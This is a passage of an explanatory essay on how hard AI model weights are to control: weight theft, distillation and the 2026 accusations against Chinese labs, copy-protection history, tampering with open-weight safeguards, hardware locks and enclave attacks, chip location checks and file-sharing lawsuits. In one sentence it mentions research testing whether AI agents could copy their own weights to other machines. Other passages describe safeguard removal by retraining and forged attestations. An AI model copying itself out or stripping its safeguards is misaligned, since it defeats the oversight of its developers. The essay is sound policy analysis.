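There is no public evidence that an outsider has stolen the weights of a leading hosted model. The confirmed thefts involved other confidential information. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message forum and read discussions of its technology, but reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

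The absence of public cases is only weak reassurance, because a company may not notice a theft and the thief may keep quiet. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated them. Nobody has confirmed this, and a spy on the staff would not necessarily have access to the weights. Researchers also test whether AI agents could copy their own weights to other machines without a human thief.

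Criminals more often steal access to a model than the model itself. Symantec researchers set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 requests. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes one group that sent the decoy detailed instructions for finding new targets and breaking into them, which allowed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of a hijacked model pays for the computing, and the attackers don't need an account that a provider could ban. But the attackers don't get a copy of the weights, so the owner can end the theft by closing the connection or cancelling the stolen password.

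### How distillation works

A competitor can also learn from a hosted model by asking it questions. This is distillation, with the hosted model as the teacher and the competitor's own model as the student. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The doctor picked up the", a teacher might give 60% to "phone", 30% to "chart" and 10% to "pen", while an untrained student gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

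*D = Σ p(teacher) × ln [p(teacher) / p(student)]*

The sum runs over all possible tokens. In this example D is 0.133, and it would be zero if the two models gave identical probabilities. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce D. If the student's probabilities change to 55%, 32% and 13%, D falls to 0.007.

A company that sells access to a hosted model usually shows customers only the text, not all these probabilities. The trainer then treats each token of the answer as the correct one and reduces −ln p(student) for that token. Averaged over many answers, this quantity equals D plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so the best student is the same as when training on the probabilities. The trainer needs many answers to get the same information from text, because one answer with "phone" in it doesn't show whether the teacher prefers "chart" to "pen".

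A developer picks questions in the area it wants to improve, collects the teacher model's answers, throws out those that fail a check (such as code that doesn't run) and trains the student model on the rest. It then tests the student and collects more examples from the teacher in the areas where the student is weak.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. Generating the examples and training the model cost less than $600. But later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its factual accuracy, and closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

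Distillation worked better when the examples showed the reasoning and the student model was stronger. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. One of these smaller models did better in mathematics and programming than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek owned R1 and could see its full reasoning, whereas companies such as OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

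### The allegations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI wrote to members of Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, including by disguised methods, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs.

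According to Reuters, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to senators dated 10 June. Anthropic claimed that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a provider has to notice that thousands of unremarkable accounts are working together. American export controls did not cover this kind of distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune.

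On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the Chinese government was probably aware. According to CyberScoop, they also claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

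Chinese officials reject the charge. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, China's embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September warning, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

The numbers of exchanges come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Even if the numbers are right, they measure how much text the accounts collected, not how much any Chinese model improved. The claim that distillation is the core of the strategy is harder to support. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, and the accused companies also publish their own training methods.

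Banning accounts will not stop all imitation. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who resell access to hosted models, record their customers' prompts and the models' answers, and sell the records as training data. A developer that buys those records does not need an account with the provider.

### What distillation leaves behind

The student is a different model with its own weights. Distillation doesn't reveal the teacher's weights, its training data or the method that produced it. It also doesn't replace the student's own basic training. If an average answer were 1,000 tokens long, the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would come to about 29 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text that went into GPT-4. The student's developer also has to obtain its own accelerators.

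Safeguards may not carry over to a distilled model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House warning that distillation can remove them. A developer can leave the original model's refusals out of the training examples. If a provider withholds a dangerous ability from the public version of its model, ordinary customers have no outputs from which to copy it.

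In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones but could not help them draw level or pull ahead. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but his estimate is close to the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured. Those lags don't show how much distillation helped developers catch up. A developer that relied entirely on distillation would have to wait for each new model to come out before imitating it, while a thief with a copy of the weights would have the model itself.

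## Copy protection on films, games and software

An ordinary file of model weights contains no lock, but film studios and software companies have spent decades trying to sell files that customers can use only in permitted ways. If one of their locks held indefinitely against someone who had the file, it would refute the third premise of the argument against AI controls, that once a copy is out, it cannot be locked, outlawed or recalled.

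### The customer has the lock and the key

Encryption works well when the sender and the receiver both want to keep a message from somebody else. With copy protection, the receiver is also the person the sender wants to guard against. Someone who buys a film must be able to watch it, so the player has to contain a key and produce an unlocked picture. The manufacturer can hide the key, but the customer owns the player and can study it for as long as they like.

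*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, says that programs are somewhat easier to protect than recordings. The maker of a program can put checks in its code and make the code hard to alter. A film or song is passive data, so protecting it also means keeping a key secret. Model weights are passive data too. Any software that does the right arithmetic can run them, so checks in the developer's software are easy to avoid.

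### The darknet argument

By "darknet", Biddle and colleagues meant any means of sharing copies, from swapping cassettes to file-sharing networks, rather than the hidden websites that the word suggests today. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. Some users of any widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

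The first assumption holds even if almost nobody can break the lock. Suppose a million people buy a film and each has a one in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. The chance that all of them fail is about 0.005%. Once one person has an unlocked copy, it will spread to people with no technical skill if the second and third assumptions hold.

Biddle and colleagues call the weakest designs "break once, break everywhere", because a method that defeats one device also defeats every other device of its kind. In a stronger design, each device has its own secrets, so attackers must break each one separately. This protects the other devices but does much less to protect a film, since the owner of one broken player can share the unlocked film.

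The paper covers goods sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous customers and excludes military and industrial secrets. It therefore applies to open-weight models but not to a hosted model whose weights only a few employees can read.

A darknet needs a way to put files in, a network, a way to search, storage, and devices that can play the files. Biddle and colleagues considered a proposal to control the devices by requiring every player to check films and music for hidden marks. They thought it would fail because attackers would extract the detectors' keys and customers would prefer players without detectors. Unlike film players, the machines that can run large AI models are already scarce.

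### DVDs and high-definition discs

The film industry launched DVDs in the late 1990s with an encryption system called the Content Scramble System. Each licensed manufacturer received a key for its players. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS appeared online that removed the encryption. Its best-known author, Jon Lech Johansen, was a 15-year-old in Norway. He and two people he knew online had used a key from a software player whose maker had hidden the key badly. The industry could have left that key off future discs, but the encryption was so weak that outsiders soon worked out other manufacturers' keys.

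In 2000 a federal court in New York barred a hacker magazine from publishing DeCSS. The program spread anyway, on websites, in newsgroups and, as Biddle and colleagues note, on T-shirts. DVD sales still kept growing for several years. Most customers had no reason to copy a disc they could rent for a few dollars, and films were still slow to download.

AACS, the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, used much stronger encryption and made leaked keys easier to withdraw. Attackers again found secrets in software players running on ordinary computers. In February 2007 a member of an online forum published a key, only 16 bytes long, that worked on all the discs released up to then. When the licensing body demanded in April that websites remove the key, many more people heard about it. On 1 May, users of the news-sharing site Digg posted it so often that the site gave up deleting it.

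The industry changed the key for new discs, and someone published the replacement within days of the discs' release. Even if the replacement had stayed secret, it would have protected only new discs, because the old key still opened the old ones. Similarly, an AI developer that has published a model's weights can put a better safeguard into the next model, but people can keep using the one already published.

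### When a few weeks are enough

Copy protection can be worth buying even if it eventually fails. Many publishers of PC games use Denuvo, a commercial system that makes a game's program hard to alter. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what this protection is worth. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, a large online shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

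Volckmann used user reviews and player counts as proxies for sales. Attackers broke the protection on some games almost at once and took much longer with others. Volckmann treated this timing as random, which let him compare cracked games with similar games that were still protected. heise online's *Games* reports that more expensive or better-reviewed games did not lose their protection sooner, which supports his method. The comparison could still be misleading if attackers chose the games people most wanted to play.

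Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives his estimates for the first week and for six weeks, and heise online gives his estimate for twelve weeks.

| When the protection fails | Estimated loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | 20% |
| After six weeks | 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Almost none |

If a game would otherwise earn $50 million, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher $10 million, and a crack after six weeks would cost $2.5 million. Delaying the crack by those six weeks would therefore save $7.5 million, minus the price of Denuvo. Volckmann suggested that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with little loss. That might please customers, many of whom blame Denuvo for making games run badly, according to HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money*. The sample ends in 2022, so the study is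 better evidence of the value of a few weeks of protection than of how long Denuvo lasts today.

Copy protection can also cost a seller money. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a copy-protected song is less useful than a pirated one, and advised sellers to compete on convenience and price. Apple removed copy protection from the music in its iTunes Store in 2009.

Denuvo's success doesn't carry over well to dangerous AI models. A game earns most of its money soon after release, but a model that can help with an attack may stay dangerous for years. A publisher can also tolerate some piracy as long as most players pay, whereas one capable person with a dangerous model might do serious harm.

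### Keeping the file on the server

Software companies found that keeping a program on their own servers protected it more reliably than any lock. Salesforce, founded in 1999, sold business software that customers used through a web browser. In online games such as *World of Warcraft* (2004), the company's servers ran the shared world, so a copied disc was of little use without an account. Piracy was only one reason for the change. Hosting also brings in regular payments and lets a company update its software for everyone at once.

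A company can require a subscription or an internet connection without withholding any part of the program from customers. When Adobe moved Photoshop and its other design programs to subscriptions in 2013, customers still installed them on their own computers, where pirates could tamper with the payment check. The city-building game *SimCity*, released the same year, required a constant connection, and its developer said the servers did much of the computing. Within two weeks, a player had altered the game to run without them. An official offline version followed a year later.

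Hosting protects an AI model more reliably than it protected *SimCity*, because customers never receive the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) assesses arrangements between hosting and full release. A developer could release most of a model and keep a few layers on its server. The user's computer would then have to exchange data with the server for every token, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. A developer could also release encrypted weights that run without being decrypted, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

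### Safeguards inside open weights

People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out any separate filter the developer supplies. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights. The usual method is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But a model that refuses to explain something may still contain the knowledge, much as an encrypted DVD still contains the film.

Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences. For each model, it found at least one kind of tampering that defeated the safeguards and left most of the model's general ability intact. As with an unlocked film, one person's success can serve everyone else, because the altered model is also a file that can be copied. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made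 thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Developers have tried to go further with unlearning, extra training meant to suppress knowledge in a finished model. Researchers measure its strength by how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge, often counted in steps, or single adjustments of the weights. Inventors often claim that their defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers test these defences, even the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

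### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Unlike a lock, this leaves nothing in the file to unlock. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag documents about biology that could be misused. In the stricter version, they removed every document with at least two keywords, about 8% of the main training data. In the other version, a small model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with harmless questions on related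 biology.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on those questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. They remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a small amount of work. The retraining took about 17 hours on two accelerators and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. They think good data might be a bigger obstacle, since the collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to create. But nobody has measured how hard it would be to assemble truly dangerous material, and anyone who did assemble it could share either the data or the retrained model.

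The filtered models could still use information that a user supplied, and they did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. An added defence reduced this ability, but no tested combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied information. A person who already has the right document may need less help from a model, though an AI agent with a search tool could find documents for a user who doesn't know where to look.

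Filtering training data seems to work for specialised facts, which come from a small share of the data, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can remove dangerous hacking skills without also removing defensive ones. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

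In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, overcoming token filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing a leading unlearning method. Overcoming document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. This was a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found, although the two teams studied different subjects and compared filtering with different defences.

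Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data, then once every 50 training steps used some of them to train the model in the opposite direction, making it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting it.

| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
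|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Documents removed, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Individual tokens removed | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Documents removed, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's original training text, and retraining overcame every safeguard in the table. These counts are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because that paper measured answers to questions rather than text prediction. Glarou and Jaggi also caution that the trend may not continue in larger models or apply to dangerous subjects.

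Even much stronger data filtering would protect only the models of developers who used it. A user who wanted the missing knowledge could switch to an open-weight model from a company that had not filtered its training data. Few companies publish enough for outsiders to compare them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious retraining before release.

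## Locks built into hardware: game consoles, secure processors and AI chips

The locks on films and PC games usually had to work on machines designed by others. Console makers design their own machines, so they can build locks into the chips. They use these locks to stop people from playing pirated games or running unapproved programs. Researchers have proposed similar locks for AI accelerators. These locks might report a chip's location or let a model run only on approved machines.

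### How a console checks its software

A program that checks other programs is useless if the device's owner has replaced it, so something must check that program too. Designers start from a root of trust, the hardware component whose correctness every later security check depends on. In a console this is usually the boot ROM, a small program built into a chip at the factory that nobody can rewrite.

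When the owner switches the console on, the processor runs the boot ROM. The boot ROM checks the bootloader, a larger program in ordinary memory, and starts it only if it has the maker's digital signature. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks each game. Engineers call this a chain of trust.

The maker signs the console's software with a private key that it keeps to itself. The console checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used for signing. A console that only checks signatures therefore doesn't have to contain a secret key, as a DVD player does. An attacker can still look for a mistake anywhere in the boot chain. The maker can usually fix the later stages with an update, but it can't change the boot ROM in consoles it has already sold.

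### The first Xbox

Microsoft launched the Xbox in November 2001. Its root of trust was a 512-byte program inside one of the chips, which contained the key to the bootloader. The key was the same in every console. Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, explains how he recovered it while working on his thesis at MIT. Reading the key from the chip would have taken an electron microscope, but the chip sent the secret program to the processor unencrypted, over an internal connection that Microsoft had assumed was too fast to tap. Commercial equipment for recording that kind of connection cost more than $25,000. Huang built his own from a $33 circuit board and a programmable chip of a kind that cost about $50.

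At this stage of the chain, Microsoft had relied on a secret key instead of a signature, so anyone with the key could write a bootloader that every Xbox would accept. Huang recommended a signature, though he doubted that the code for one would fit into 512 bytes. He estimated that encrypting the internal connection would have raised the connection's power use more than tenfold.

### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

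Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in 2006, used digital signatures, but Sony made a mistake when it produced them. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan et al., 2010), presented at a hackers' conference that December, showed how to calculate Sony's private key from signatures that anyone could read.

To sign a program, the maker first computes its hash, a number *z* that serves as the program's fingerprint, and picks a random number *k*. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The first depends only on *k*. The second also depends on the private key, *d*:

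*s = k⁻¹(z + rd)*

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number dozens of digits long, and *k⁻¹* is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*. Outsiders can see *r*, *s* and *z*, which leaves them with one equation and two unknowns, *k* and *d*. More signatures don't help as long as each has a new *k*, because each new equation adds a new unknown.

Sony used the same *k* repeatedly. Two signatures with the same *k* also have the same *r*, so there are two equations for the same two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes *d*:

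*s₁ − s₂ = k⁻¹(z₁ − z₂)*, so *k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂)*

Putting *k* back into the first equation gives the private key:

*d = (s₁k − z₁)/r*

Suppose, for example, that the prime is 23, *r* is 10, and the two signatures have *z₁* = 9, *s₁* = 2 and *z₂* = 15, *s₂* = 17. Then *k* = (9 − 15)/(2 − 17) = 6/15. This equals 5, because 5 × 15 = 75, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. The private key is *d* = (2 × 5 − 9)/10 = 1/10. This equals 7, because 7 × 10 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

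With the private key, outsiders could sign programs as if they were Sony. The attack on the signatures needed no access to Sony's offices and no special equipment. Sony could update most of the later software in the chain but not the two loaders at its root.

The PlayStation 3 still lasted about four years before hackers broke it, while most of the devices in the group's comparison lasted a year or less. The group's explanation was that hobbyists had less reason to attack the console because Sony at first let owners install Linux on it. By the group's count, hackers broke the console 12 months after Sony removed that option.

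### The Nintendo Switch

In April 2018, the ReSwitched team published details of a flaw in the Nintendo Switch's boot ROM. A programming error in the chip's recovery mode let people run their own code despite the signature checks. The flaw affected every Switch then on the market, according to Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018). HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit* reports that around 15 million had shipped by then.

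According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of hardware threats, Nintendo could fix the flaw only in newly made consoles. The consoles' chip came from Nvidia, now the leading maker of AI accelerators. A similar mistake in an accelerator's boot ROM would affect every chip of that design until its owner retired it.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, to resist physical attacks by its owners. Chen (2019), writing for Microsoft in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, reported that nobody had cracked it for piracy or cheating in almost six years. The design also limited what an attacker could gain from one successful attack. Each layer of software had its own protection, and the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not open later updates. The boot ROM was the only exception, according to the abstract of a RE//verse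 conference talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

In that talk, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first successful attack on the boot ROM. He had to develop his own tools to observe the chip, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). The attack disturbs the power supply twice to make the chip skip some of its protections. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that each disturbance succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding reliable settings took millions more attempts.

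No update can repair the flaw, but it affects only early Xbox One hardware. Weston's Microsoft presentation *Hardening With Hardware* (2018) lists protection against such disturbances among the features of the later Xbox One X. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes the attack as impractical for widespread use.

The Xbox One is good evidence that a lock can hold against a machine's owner for a long time. Its lock held for twelve years, which is longer than most AI accelerators stay competitive. But people had less reason to attack this console, because from 2016 Microsoft let them run their own programs in a developer mode. A government that wanted to unlock thousands of AI chips would also have a stronger motive and more money than a hobbyist.

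The third premise of the argument against AI controls is that nobody can lock a copy once it is in circulation. The Xbox One weakens this premise, but only for files that depend on a particular machine. An ordinary weights file runs on any suitable hardware, so to lock one in the same way, a developer would have to encrypt the weights and control which machines received the key.

### Secure processors in data centres

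Intel and AMD already sell server processors that are meant to protect data from the server's operator. Part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, encrypts the data it stores in the server's memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it is running the code the customer wanted. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this lets a customer keep data hidden from the cloud provider that runs the machine. An AI developer could likewise release the key that decrypts its model's weights only to processors that produce a satisfactory attestation.

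Researchers published three attacks on these processors in September and October 2025. All three required physical access to a server so that the attacker could place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced the first, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, which SecurityWeek covered in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third attack, in which they and another colleague extended WireTap to newer machines.

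| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Read protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from newer Intel servers and signing keys from an AMD server |

The low prices are important because earlier researchers had estimated that tapping a server's memory cost about $170,000. WireTap took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

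WireTap and TEE.fail worked because the memory encryption was deterministic. Writing the same data to the same place always produced the same encrypted text, so an observer could recognise repeated values and use them to work out a key. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, compared with 1 TB for the server version. As with the first Xbox, stronger protection would have made a fast machine more expensive or less capable.

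Once Chuang and colleagues had an Intel attestation key, they could sign false statements about what a server was running. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check without breaking into the Nvidia chip. They presented an attestation from a different computer while running an AI program with no protection.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel replied to the first two attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to stop people with physical access, though an optional mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel repeated this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

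This position makes sense for a bank that rents servers in a guarded building from a company it broadly trusts. It helps a government that wants to control AI chips abroad much less, because the people guarding the building may be trying to defeat the lock.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what people compute on chips they own. In early 2021, graphics cards for gamers were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, earning coins by performing huge numbers of calculations. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a card that detected Ethereum mining and slowed it to roughly half speed. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card) checked one another to prevent owners from removing the limit.

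In March Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in a test version of the driver. It introduced a stronger limiter on new cards in May. By August, miners had software that ran cards with the limiter at about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Neither method required opening a chip. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about four months after the full bypass, so the limiter had reduced mining for much of the time that it mattered.

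An equivalent limiter for AI would be harder to make effective, because Ethereum mining was one well-defined calculation, whereas people can arrange the training of a model in many ways. Training also uses much the same arithmetic as inference and many scientific programs, so the chip could not easily distinguish a forbidden task from a permitted one. A limit on how many chips can work together might be easier to enforce, because it would not depend on recognising the task.

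### Checking where an AI chip is

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave preliminary ratings of how close various controls were to being usable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. A "high" rating means no technical hurdles remain, "medium" means the control still needs significant work, and "low" means it lacks even a working prototype.

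| Control | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Tracking location with secure hardware on the chip | Low |
| Restricting what a chip can do with hardware on the chip | Low |
| Making models that run only on specific hardware | Low |

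In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from how quickly the chip answered Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 km from the server by fibre, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster.

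For this to work, the server must identify which chip is answering. Each chip can have a unique secret key for signing its answers. If someone extracts that key, an ordinary computer in a permitted country can answer in the chip's place. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues made a similar substitution by using one machine's attestation for work done on another.

After learning of TEE.fail, some services that relied on secure processors began to check that the processors were in trusted data centres. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only listed processors at sites known to be secure. These defences are sensible for a cloud customer, but they create a problem for location checks, because an attestation that is trustworthy only when the chip is in a guarded building can't by itself prove where the chip is.

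Unique keys at least ensure that breaking one chip doesn't open the others. Suppose each accelerator took 45 minutes to break, as with WireTap. Breaking 10,000 would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of work for one technician. That might deter a small smuggler, but a state could assign 50 technicians and finish in a month. The actual time per chip could be much longer, because an accelerator's memory is usually inside the same package as the processor and is harder to tap than a server's memory modules. It could also be much shorter if there were a flaw in the boot ROM or the maker's signing process.

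### Weights that run only on approved chips

A developer could encrypt its weights and give the key only to approved chips, so that a stolen copy of the encrypted file would be unusable. Barnett and colleagues also mention models designed to work properly only on specific hardware, which a thief couldn't easily run elsewhere. Both methods would add a barrier to theft but wouldn't help with weights that a developer had already published in ordinary form.

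As with films, giving each device its own key protects the devices better than the file. Suppose 10,000 chips hold the same encrypted model, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of leaking the decrypted weights. The chance that at least one chip leaks them is 63%, and a single leak is enough to "break once, break everywhere" because the decrypted weights can be copied. If the same chips were only reporting their locations, one failure would mean losing control of a single chip.

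Hardware-bound weights are most useful where a developer controls the machines or trusts the people who do. The lock can then protect against hackers who get into the network and against employees without access to the servers. It gives much weaker protection if the developer sends the encrypted model to customers around the world, because each customer has time to attack the hardware in private.

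### Adding inspections to the locks

A lock on a chip doesn't have to last forever if someone regularly checks the chip. Nuclear inspectors already use seals, which show that somebody has opened a container but don't prevent it. Seals on AI servers would be valuable because the Battering RAM attack can be carried out without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven. An inspector might find nothing wrong with the software but could still see that the seal was broken.

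Inspectors would not have to examine every server. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed servers and its operator has opened 300 of them to disable a location check. An inspector who examines 100 servers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the operator has opened only one server to copy a model's weights, the chance falls to 1%. Inspections are therefore better at catching large-scale tampering with chips than at preventing a single theft of weights. The calculation assumes that the operator can't forge the seals, but a state might be able to forge them.

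Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, in data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit than the homes of 15 million Switch owners. Running a finished model takes much less hardware. A user ran GrEarl's reduced version of Kimi K3 on one server with eight accelerators, and a server that size could go unnoticed in an ordinary office building.

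Inspections also require the government's consent. If it agrees, locks on the chips can reduce how much inspectors need to monitor between visits. If it refuses, it can give its own engineers years of undisturbed access to the chips, and the locks would have to withstand their attempts to break them without any support from inspections.

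## Legal action against file-sharing networks

From 1999 onwards, record companies and film studios also sued the companies that ran file-sharing networks, the people who used them and eventually the firms that supplied the internet connections. A lawsuit can be worth bringing if it makes copying riskier or less convenient for most people, whereas a digital lock has to hold against everyone who has the file. Economists have measured the effects of several of these legal campaigns.

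### From Napster to The Pirate Bay

Napster, launched in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs went directly between users, but every search went through the company's servers, which kept an index of who had which song. Record companies sued that December. In February 2001 an appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, because it knew about the copying and could have blocked much of it. Napster installed a filter that it said was 99.4% effective, but the judge wanted 100%. The company closed its network in July 2001.

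Grokster and StreamCast gave away rival file-sharing programs that had no central index. Users' computers passed search requests to one another, so the companies couldn't stop an individual search, and two lower courts ruled in their favour. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that they could still be liable for encouraging illegal copying. They had advertised to former Napster users, made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files and earned more when people copied more. Grokster shut down that November, but its program stayed on people's computers.

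BitTorrent, the system later used to spread the LLaMA weights, separates copying from searching. Bram Cohen invented it to distribute large files efficiently and released it in 2001, before the Grokster ruling. The program originally had no search function, so people found files through websites offering small "torrent" files that identified what to download. Since BitTorrent itself had plenty of lawful uses, rights holders took legal action against the websites.

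The best-known target was The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site. Police seized its servers in May 2006, but it was back online within three days. In April 2009 a Swedish court sentenced four men connected with the site to a year in prison each, but the site stayed up. In 2012 it replaced most of its torrent files with magnet links, short strings of text that let computers find one another without a central server. A user then packed all the site's links, about 1.6 million, into a 90 MB file, which takes about seven seconds to download at 100 Mbit/s. Napster had shut down when its central index was closed, but by 2012 anyone could keep a copy of The Pirate Bay's index.

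### Suing the people who shared

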